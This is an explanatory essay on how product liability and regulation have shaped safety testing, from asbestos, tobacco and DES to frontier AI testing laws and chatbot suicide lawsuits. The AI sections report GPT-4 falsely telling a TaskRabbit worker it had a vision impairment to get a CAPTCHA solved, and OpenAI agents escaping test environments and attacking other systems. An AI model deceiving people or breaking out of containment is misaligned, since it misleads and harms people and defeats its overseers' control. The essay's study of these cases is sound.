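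In the 1930s asbestos companies paid for animal studies of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, under an agreement that kept the results private until the companies chose to release them. Wagner also cites records that Johns-Manville, a leading producer, had a policy of not telling sick employees exactly what was wrong with them, because it feared compensation claims. A British government report had publicly linked asbestos dust to lung disease in 1930, but the best-known American study came out only in 1964. In that study, Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, and his colleagues used union records to follow 632 insulation workers. They found 45 deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining, when they would have expected about seven.

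Clarence Borel, an insulation worker from Texas, brought the first successful suit against the asbestos manufacturers. He died before the trial, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1973, about forty years after the private studies and nine years after Selikoff's. Sanders (2009) suggests that this case started the rise in lawsuits over toxic substances. By 1992, people had filed more than 200,000 asbestos claims.

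Researchers outside the tobacco industry published their evidence much sooner. In 1950 British and American studies found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette company R. J. Reynolds, wrote in a confidential survey that clinical studies tended to confirm the link. Later that year American researchers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice. The industry publicly kept demanding more proof for decades.

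Smokers began suing in 1954, but no jury awarded damages until the *Cipollone* case in 1988, and an appeals court overturned that award. Grady Carter of Florida, who collected about $1.1 million in 2001, is usually counted as the first individual smoker to be paid. Public evidence had not been enough in earlier cases, partly because the companies could argue that smokers had chosen the risk. Carter's lawyers could also show the jury internal company documents that had leaked in 1994.

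A company that studied this history might decide not to do safety research, so that it would have no results to hide. Wagner thinks the ruin of firms caught with damaging research may have deterred others from doing any, especially on products already on the market.

### What companies left untested

In 1984 the National Research Council reviewed how much anyone knew about the toxicity of chemicals on the American market. Wagner gives its estimates of the share of each group for which there was enough information for at least a partial assessment of the health hazards:

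| Type of substance | Share that could be partly assessed |
|---|---|
| Food additives | 95% |
| Pesticides | 94% |
| Drugs | 92% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 62% |
| Largely unregulated chemicals | about 10% |

Makers of additives, pesticides, drugs and ordinary chemicals all faced lawsuits, but laws required far less testing of ordinary chemicals. This comparison is some of the best evidence that mandates produced testing that liability had not. Cosmetics complicate the comparison, because they were tested even though most of their ingredients did not need approval before sale. Fear of lawsuits may explain some of that testing, since a rash appears quickly and people know what they put on their skin. Companies may also have kept some results private, although Wagner doubts that secret testing was widespread.

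Wagner also examined 43 little-studied chemicals. A typical one had between 10 and 1,000 patent mentions for every toxicity study, so companies were finding new uses for these chemicals much faster than anyone was studying their dangers. The number of court cases about a chemical correlated closely with the number of studies of exposed people (0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Wagner takes this as a sign that research leads to lawsuits, but lawsuits also attract researchers, and a few heavily litigated chemicals could account for much of the correlation. Long-term animal studies showed no such link to court cases, which Wagner found puzzling.

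A study can hurt a company even if its product is probably safe, as happened with Merrell's morning sickness drug Bendectin. Lawsuits multiplied after a 1979 study suggested a link with birth defects. Merrell withdrew the drug in 1983, and scientists came to believe it had at most a weak effect. According to an account that Wagner cites, any research Merrell did after the suits began was a "lose-lose proposition", because plaintiffs would use an unfavorable result against the company and look for flaws in a favorable one.

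### The duty to test

Careful testing can also help a company in court by supporting the argument that it took reasonable care. OpenAI made this argument in 2025 when a family sued it over their teenage son's suicide. Some states excuse manufacturers from liability for dangers that the best research of the time could not have revealed. Wagner considers this protection unreliable, because plaintiffs can often sue in a state that doesn't offer it, and a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short.

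Courts also recognise a duty to test. The judges in Borel's case wrote that "a manufacturer has a duty to test and inspect his product", and that the testing should match the danger. In 1953 a federal appeals court applied such a duty to a truck maker in a case about a part with a hidden flaw. In 1970 a California court applied it to a company that had never tested the strength of tubing that doctors threaded into patients' hearts. The truck and tubing cases involved physical faults, so the plaintiffs did not need years of medical research to show what had hurt them.

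The duty to test is hard to enforce when a disease develops slowly. A victim may be able to prove that the company should have tested its product, but she must also prove that the product made her ill, and the missing test might have been the only way to find out.

Jurors sometimes overcome this problem. Wagner notes that when juries awarded damages on weak scientific evidence, the company had often been grossly careless about testing. Research on jury decisions found that people sided with the victim more often when they heard about the company's negligence as well as the evidence on causation. A company that avoids testing therefore risks angering a jury.

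The A. H. Robins Company took that risk with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb. Its staff warned that the long-term safety data were inadequate and that nobody had properly tested the device's string, which could carry bacteria into the womb. Robins stopped American sales in 1974. Plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that a recall that year would have cost about $50 million. Robins instead spent almost $500 million on settlements and legal bills and filed for bankruptcy in 1985. Courts held both its failure to test and its concealment of bad results against it. Ignorance gave Robins little protection, because women became ill while still wearing the device and doctors could see the connection.

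The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. But a company can only report what it has found out, so the law gives it another reason not to look for risks, as Polinsky and Shavell warned about duties to disclose. Only about 17% of companies' notices about new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety. The Environmental Protection Agency could also order tests, but the procedure was so cumbersome that by 1989 it had complete results for only six chemicals. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

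Another approach is to make companies pay for failing to do research. Berger and Wagner both proposed in 1997 that victims should not have to prove causation in the usual way if the company had failed to do basic research. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", in which a court makes the defendant pay for the missing research. Courts would then have to decide which studies a company should have done, whereas under testing mandates regulators decide.

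### The same problem in AI

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan applies this argument to AI developers. A developer that investigates its model's dangers can point to its diligence in court, but its records may also help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury and that the developer knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan suspects that AI developers have more reason than car or chemical makers to avoid such knowledge, because regulators can order those makers to test. California and New York now require frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols, which narrows the difference.

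The need to prove causation can also give a developer a legal reason to choose the riskier way to release a model, which is to publish its weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy). The developer then has no record of what people do with those copies, so the victims of a cyberattack will struggle to show that the attackers used that model. If the developer instead runs the model on its own servers, its logs may provide that proof. Under negligence, however, the developer must also consider that a jury might find the decision to publish the weights careless.

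Ramakrishnan expects courts to ask for less proof of causation when a developer has clearly been careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court held that when a careless act makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. If courts applied this rule to a developer that skipped a standard test, the developer would be less protected by not knowing about a danger. The rule is harder to apply where nobody has established which tests a careful developer runs.

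Fear of lawsuits should therefore encourage testing when the product is not yet on sale and any injuries would appear quickly and be easy to trace, especially if jurors would expect a particular test. It should discourage testing when the harm is slow or looks like a common illness, many people already use the product, and outsiders are unlikely to study it. AI developers can test a new model before it has hurt anyone, which favours testing. But a new model often resembles one that people already use, so a bad result could also become evidence about the older model.

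### Harm that is late, hard to trace or thinly spread

From the 1940s, drug companies sold the hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. They had not tested it on pregnant mice, and the jury in *Bichler v. Eli Lilly*, a case New York's highest court decided in 1982, found that such tests would have shown that DES could cause cancer. In 1971 doctors linked the drug to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. By then many daughters could not find out which of about 200 companies had made their mothers' pills.

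In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman whose mother had taken DES sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. A company that had sold 10% of the DES would pay about 10% of the damages, roughly the share of the harm it had probably caused.

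Market-share liability helps victims who know which product hurt them but not which company made it. The DES daughters knew the drug was the cause because their cancer was extremely rare in young women, and courts could divide liability by market share because all the companies had sold essentially the same drug. Few other products meet both conditions, and courts have mostly refused to extend the rule.

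A long delay weakens liability even when victims are certain to win. At 7% interest, a company can cover $1 million of damages due in thirty years by setting aside about $131,000 today. Many of the managers who decide whether to test will also have retired by then.

Common diseases raise another problem, because courts usually ask whether the product more likely than not caused the plaintiff's illness. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 people get a certain cancer anyway, and exposure to a chemical raises the number to 150. The chance that the chemical caused any one exposed patient's cancer is only 33%, so all 150 could lose and the maker would pay nothing, even though the chemical caused 50 of the cancers. If exposure instead raised the number to 210, the chance would be 52% and all 210 could win, including the 100 who would have become ill anyway.

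Some risks are too small to detect in any practical experiment. Wagner cites a calculation that a laboratory would have to expose three million animals, and keep another three million for comparison, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. This again follows from the 3/n rule. A one-in-a-million risk would still mean 300 cancers in a population of 300 million.

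Small losses may never reach a court. If a product causes ten million people to lose $20 each, the harm totals $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. Class actions, which combine many claims in one suit, partly solve this problem. But judges may refuse to combine claims if people's exposures and illnesses differ too much, as the Supreme Court did with an asbestos settlement in 1997. Dewees and Trebilcock compared five kinds of accident and concluded that liability seems to deter car accidents best and environmental harm worst. Environmental harm is often slow, widespread and hard to trace.

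### Harm larger than the firm can pay

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of its asbestos liabilities. The trust that compensated its victims paid early claimants a much larger share of their losses than later claimants. A company that can foresee bankruptcy from its liabilities has less reason to prevent the harm, because it can't lose more than it owns.

Hylton (2013) notes in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability* that, in simple models, negligence and strict liability make firms about equally careful. This does not hold when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the more profitable release would cause $5 trillion in damage and the other $1 trillion.

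Suppose that the developer is worth $800 billion and that the more dangerous release would earn it an extra $1 billion. Under strict liability, a disaster from either release would cost the developer everything it has, so its expected loss is the same for both: 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion. It therefore chooses the more dangerous release for the extra profit, although this raises society's expected loss from $10 billion to $50 billion.

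Under negligence, the developer keeps its assets after a disaster if a jury finds that it took reasonable care. Suppose the safer release lowers the chance of losing in court from 90% to 70%. That 20-point difference is worth $1.6 billion to the developer, more than the extra profit from the more dangerous release, so it chooses the safer one. A 10-point difference would be worth only $800 million, and the developer would choose the more dangerous release. Negligence therefore encourages the safer choice only if juries can tell the two releases apart. After a disaster of either size, they might blame the developer whatever it had done.

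Ramakrishnan's other example has a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion and three safety programmes to choose from. The last two columns add the cost of each programme to the expected loss under strict liability:

| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Total for the developer | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
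| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, though the comprehensive one is best for society. Strict liability still does some good here, because the developer can lower the chance of losing its $5 billion.

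Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. If courts draw a clear line, the figures support this only for the advanced one. When courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, it costs the developer $50 million and removes its liability, while the basic programme costs a total of $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, it is cheaper for the developer to run the basic one and risk bankruptcy. The comprehensive programme becomes its cheapest choice only if it has more than $30 billion in assets, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability.

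*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) compares how two standards of liability affect firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Under strict liability, such a firm may take too little care. Under negligence, it will take the care that courts require if it has enough to lose, because a firm that takes that care owes nothing. Below some level of assets, neither standard is enough to make a firm take proper care. Lawmakers can require such firms to carry insurance or to take specified precautions before anyone is hurt. For AI, Ramakrishnan favours regulation in which officials or independent experts check that developers are investigating the risks of their models.

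## How did safety testing of frontier AI begin?

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, and by 2024 the leading developers had committed in writing to testing each new generation of models. The first law to require such tests took effect in the European Union in August 2025. Frontier AI went from its first major outside tests to a testing mandate in about three years, while cars took more than thirty. The first prominent lawsuit over a chatbot user's death came in October 2024, when most testing programmes already existed.

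Developers test models for two kinds of harm. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Other tests check whether a model could harm its users, for example by encouraging a suicidal teenager. The new laws mostly concern the severe harms, while the best-known lawsuits concern harm to users.

### Testing GPT-4

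Some testing came before GPT-4. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months while it studied possible misuse. In November 2022 Stanford researchers published a comparison of 30 language models that included scores for toxic and biased output.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card* describes how more than 50 outside experts tested the model in between. They mostly did red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Those who studied weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, but they could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Security experts found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at writing code to exploit them.

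The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and earn the money to keep running. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. Beth Barnes, who led the work, explains in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that the model had no good way to use the internet, so a person browsed for it, following its instructions. In one task, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

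ARC found that GPT-4 was not effective at copying itself. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI accepted that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

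OpenAI tested separately for harm to users. It built automated tests that prompted the model and measured how often it gave advice on self-harm or crime, or produced hate speech. After testing similar versions, OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that they would carry out internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the testing was to cover misuse, risks to society and national security concerns such as biology and cybersecurity. Eight more companies made the same promise in September.

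The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the promise to test covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, so a company could release a model as capable as GPT-4 without testing it. The commitments also set no minimum standard for the tests.

Company policies soon filled in some of the detail. Barnes had argued in June 2023 that a developer should have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, because using a dangerous model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, called for new tests whenever the effective computing power used in training had grown fourfold, and for stronger safeguards if a model reached certain danger levels. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with a similar framework in May 2024. That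 month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies.

These policies began routine testing for dangerous capabilities inside firms, because they committed developers to planned tests of future models. Each company still chose its own tests and danger levels, and could rewrite its policy.

### Government institutes

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart within its national standards agency. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

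The institutes gave governments their own testing staff, but companies took part by agreement and the institutes could not block a release. In May 2024 the British institute published one of the first official comparisons of dangerous capabilities, covering five models from major developers. It did not name the models, so customers could not use the results to choose a safer one, the way car buyers could use the government's crash ratings.

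### The first legal duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first American duty on safety testing of frontier AI. It required developers of the largest models to report the results of their red teaming to the government, but did not require them to run tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale danger to health, safety, security, rights or society that comes from the most capable models. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act, says that providers should do the necessary evaluations, particularly before first putting a model on the market, and may use their own staff or outside testers.

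The Act does not list the tests, but a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Under its safety chapter, companies must bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already shown to comply, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show the Commission that it meets the law in another adequate way.

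California and New York require less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside evaluators. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model.

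The law lets developers choose their own tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that developers need only say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

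| Law | In force | Does it require tests? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Yes, including adversarial testing | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Only those in the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Only those in the company's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

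Both states can fine a company for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise to run tests, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The European duty is closer to the American drug law of 1938, which also left open which tests were adequate. Unlike that law, the European duty does not make developers wait for a regulator's review before release.

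The state laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The frameworks therefore need not cover a chatbot that contributes to one teenager's death. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, gives injured people no right to sue over a violation but, like the car safety law of 1966, leaves their rights under existing law intact.

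### Enforcement and access in 2026

The Commission could not enforce Article 55 during the first year it was binding. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order companies to reduce risks, restrict or recall models, and fine companies. The Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed the code and that it still prefers to start with technical discussions. It may lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate.

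On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such incidents, because it exempts models used for research before they go on the market. If they are right, the first European testing mandate does not require companies to run the tests safely.

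The United States still has no federal law that requires tests of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Developers may not feel free to refuse, however, because the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell what testing it involved.

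Outside evaluators now see much more than ARC did in 2022. Barnes's team has become a separate nonprofit, METR. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Neither company had a legal duty to grant this access. The European code calls for external evaluators but does not require companies to let them work inside the firm.

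### The lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The companies argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed most of the suit to go ahead. Florida follows section 402A, which does not define "product" and gives only physical examples, such as a car and a chair. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and they disagree about social media platforms. Judge Anne Conway held that the app is a product where the claims concern defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. She was also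 not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and it did not decide whether the app was defective. But it opened a way to sue over a chatbot's design, much as *Larsen* did for crash protection in cars. It also showed how a company's research can be used against it in court. Garcia alleged that Google's own reports had revealed defects in the model behind the app, and Conway accepted that this could support an inference that Google knew of the danger.

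Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents say that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, became his suicide coach. They also make the most direct claim yet about inadequate testing. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, they allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024 to get ahead of Google, and that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to seven days. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

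The allegation has also appeared in other cases. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats it and quotes an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." But the hurried week may have had little to do with Adam's death. The *Washington Post*, which first reported it in July 2024, described the tests as part of a new procedure for preventing catastrophic harm. Spending longer testing whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks would probably not have shown how it treated a suicidal teenager.

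The Raines' other criticism relates more closely to Adam's death. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes their complaint that OpenAI tested even its later model, GPT-5, almost entirely with isolated prompts. Adam had talked to ChatGPT for months. A model that refuses a single request for suicide advice may still give it in a long conversation, so a good score on isolated prompts could be misleading.

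State governments have since also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

### Why developers tested

When OpenAI recruited its testers in 2022, no court had ruled on whether a chatbot was a product. OpenAI's lawyers could still have foreseen product liability suits. Microsoft, its main investor, had already warned shareholders in annual reports that problems with AI could lead to legal liability. Such a warning is evidence that a company had considered lawsuits, but not that the risk of being sued led it to run any tests.

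Two accounts from people involved in the testing give other reasons and do not mention lawsuits. Barnes said her team focused on the risk of AI taking over because a system that seeks power and needs no human operator could do almost unlimited damage. OpenAI wrote that it chose areas for red teaming based on known risks of language models and what users were interested in. It added that its way of finding experts probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

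The companies were thinking about regulation by July 2023. ASIS International's *Major Tech Companies Commit to Voluntarily Regulate Development of AI* quotes Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, as saying that policymakers were considering new laws and that the White House commitments would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion. Like the carmakers' offer of voluntary standards in 1966, the commitments may have been partly an attempt to shape or delay a law. By 2025 California's legislators described published safety frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had established voluntarily.

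A company that tested because it feared lawsuits would have little reason to say so, which makes its choice of tests better evidence of motive than its public statements. OpenAI let outsiders test whether GPT-4 could copy itself across the internet, something that had never injured anyone. If liability had been the main cause of testing, we would expect developers to have concentrated on harms that victims could already sue over. OpenAI also tested for self-harm advice. Concern about lawsuits may have contributed to that, but so could concern about users or bad publicity.

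The strongest sign that lawsuits affected testing comes after the Raine suit. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it said its standard tests for new models would also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI was under other pressure too. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children, and bereaved parents, including Adam's father, had testified in the Senate. But the new tests covered much the same kind of harm as the lawsuit, and no law required OpenAI to add them.

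## How slowly and narrowly would liability have brought testing to frontier AI?

Liability alone would probably have led the leading AI developers to test for harm to users within three to six years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Tests for criminal misuse would probably have taken seven to nineteen years to arrive, and tests for catastrophic dangers might not have become routine until after a catastrophe. These ranges are judgments based on the few AI lawsuits so far and the obstacles that slowed earlier suits, because the histories of cars, drugs and household goods show only the minimum delay.

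### What the estimate assumes

Suppose AI had progressed exactly as it did, with the same courts, but developers had tested their models only for usefulness. In this scenario, OpenAI recruits no outside experts to test GPT-4, no company makes promises to the White House or publishes a safety framework, and no legislature requires tests, though legislators can still change who can sue and for what. A developer runs a safety test only if it expects the test to lower its legal costs. For each kind of harm, the delay runs from November 2022 until the leading developers routinely test new models for it.

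Liability would also be weaker without voluntary testing. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan adds that developers' safety promises to governments might support a wider legal duty, because governments may have relied on those promises when they chose not to regulate. If no developer tested, an injured person would have no such standard or promise to cite and would have to persuade a jury that the whole industry was careless.

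The estimates' least realistic assumption is that legislators would do nothing, since Congress passed several earlier safety laws within a year of a scandal. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the state's AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The estimates therefore describe how long liability would take if no law required testing first.

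### Why AI could be quicker or slower than cars

AI developers have faced mature liability law from the start. Carmakers had sold cars for years before *MacPherson* let ordinary drivers in New York sue them, and for decades before *Larsen* required them to design for collisions. An AI company has had a duty of reasonable care since its first release, because negligence law covers any activity that foreseeably endangers people or their property. The leading developers are also rich enough to attract lawyers who work for a share of the damages.

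Evidence also survives better in chatbot cases. Helen Henningsen's crash wrecked the part of the car that had failed, but a jury can read a chatbot's replies to the victim years later. The logs do not show why the model produced those replies or whether a test would have caught the fault.

It is still unclear whether software is legally a product. Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly settled the question, and the ruling in Megan Garcia's favour came from a federal trial judge. Where courts treat software as a service, a victim has to prove negligence. Most software also comes with a contract that disclaims the maker's liability, as new cars did before *Henningsen*. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls this protection a "liability wall" and expects AI to end it. He thinks it is already weakening, and cites a suit against Snap over a phone filter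 that displayed the user's speed.

Expert witnesses may also be scarce. Many of the people who could explain a model to a jury have worked for the developers, and some may still own shares in them. Independent testers need the developers' permission to study unreleased models. Lawyers who sued carmakers in the 1960s faced a similar shortage of experts.

### Harm to users

A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is a visible injury with an obvious plaintiff. Garcia sued less than two years after ChatGPT's release, and the judge let most of her case proceed seven months later. Ramakrishnan lists seven later suits against OpenAI, all filed on 6 November 2025, and one from that December over a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT endorsed his delusions about her.

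The first cases began to settle in January 2026, when Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four related ones, so no jury decided what a careful developer would have tested. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect settlements to slow the law's development, since most viable claims never reach a judgment. Those that do can take several years or even decades.

A company can respond to a lawsuit before a judgment, and OpenAI announced new mental health tests two months after the Raine family sued. OpenAI already had staff and methods for measuring dangerous advice, whereas a developer in the imagined history would have had to hire the staff and develop the methods first. But that developer's lawyers would have wanted the tests quickly, because a company that had never tested its chatbot on a suicidal user would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable precautions.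 Developers used that defence in every case that Ramakrishnan found over a model's dangerous behaviour, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

The first suit came after about two years. If a ruling that worried the industry took another six to twelve months, and companies then took six months to three years to build their tests, the total would be three to six years. A test shared by all developers might take one to four years more, because each company could wait for another to pay for it, and none would be eager to publish a bad score.

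These tests would be narrow, covering suicide, violence and perhaps delusions, and would probably start with children. Negligence law rarely compensates emotional harm on its own, so a child whom a chatbot drew into sexual conversations might have no negligence claim if distress was her only injury. Companies could also reduce their legal risk without testing. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which removed many potential plaintiffs.

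Not every defendant is rich, either. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists a bankruptcy filing by Character.AI among the news of October 2026. Whatever caused the filing, people with new claims against the company may collect little.

### Misuse against other people

The victim of a crime is in a much weaker position. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. If she finds out, the developer can argue that the thief caused her loss. Courts usually accept that defence if the crime was unforeseeable. Developers' own warnings about misuse make such crimes easier to foresee, but many of those warnings came from tests that don't take place in the imagined history.

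A company may not be liable for misuse of its product even if the misuse was foreseeable. Some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for shootings because they thought such suits were bad policy, though states have differed widely. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers and dealers from most suits over crimes committed with their products.

Another obstacle is that negligence law seldom lets a stranger recover a purely financial loss, and hackers and fraudsters mostly take money. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty where a model itself does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer. That duty would do less for someone robbed by a human criminal who used the model as a tool.

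The victim must also show that the missing test would have prevented the harm. Even if she proves that a careful developer would have checked how well its model wrote malicious code, she must still prove that the developer would then have delayed the model or added a safeguard, and that this would have stopped the attack. Courts sometimes relax such requirements. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, some judges let the jury presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Courts may be less willing to relax the requirements when a criminal could have switched to a rival's model.

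Three to seven years might pass after ChatGPT's release before a victim traces a serious loss to one model and sues. A ruling that developers owe such victims a duty would probably need an appeal, and state courts could disagree, so another three to eight years seems reasonable. Companies might then take one to four years to make tests routine, for a total of seven to nineteen years. The first tests would probably check whether models help with attacks that destroy property or injure people, because courts compensate those harms most readily.

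### Escaped agents

A developer can also cause harm with a model it never sold. In mid-July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to New Vision's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which a computer worm escapes from a developer's test and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could be liable under existing law.

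Within eleven weeks, on 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants a court order against further unauthorised access and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". An order could force the company to contain its agents better, but it would not make OpenAI or its rivals expect to pay large damages after the next escape.

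Damages may be hard to win. Product liability probably does not cover a model that its maker only uses internally, because the maker has not sold it. Negligence does cover internal use, but some losses still have no remedy. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that keeps entering a company's database without damaging it. The company may spend a lot on investigating and protecting itself, but tort law currently gives it no way to recover that money.

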